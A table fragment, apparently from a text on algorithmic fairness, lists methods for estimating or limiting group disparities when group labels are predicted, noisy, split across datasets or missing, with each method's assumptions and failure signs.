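| Predicted labels and a small sample of true ones | Upper and lower estimates of the gap, or training that limits the upper one | The sample is representative, and both covariances have the same sign | The signs differ or are unclear |
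| Predicted labels with known error rates | Worst-case limits on the gap, and a correction that centres them on zero | The predictor is as accurate on new applicants as in testing | The limits are wider than any acceptable gap |
| Group and outcome in separate datasets | A range of possible gaps | Both datasets describe the same population | The range is too wide to show which group is worse off |
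| Labels with errors of unknown pattern | Robust training | The assumed maximum share of errors is high enough | The model gives almost everyone the same decision |
| No labels | Adversarial reweighting, tuned for overall accuracy or with stand-in groups | Features and outcomes reveal the groups that need protection, and recorded outcomes are mostly correct | Overall accuracy falls, or the people with the highest weights mostly have wrong outcomes; only a labelled sample can reveal a remaining gap |
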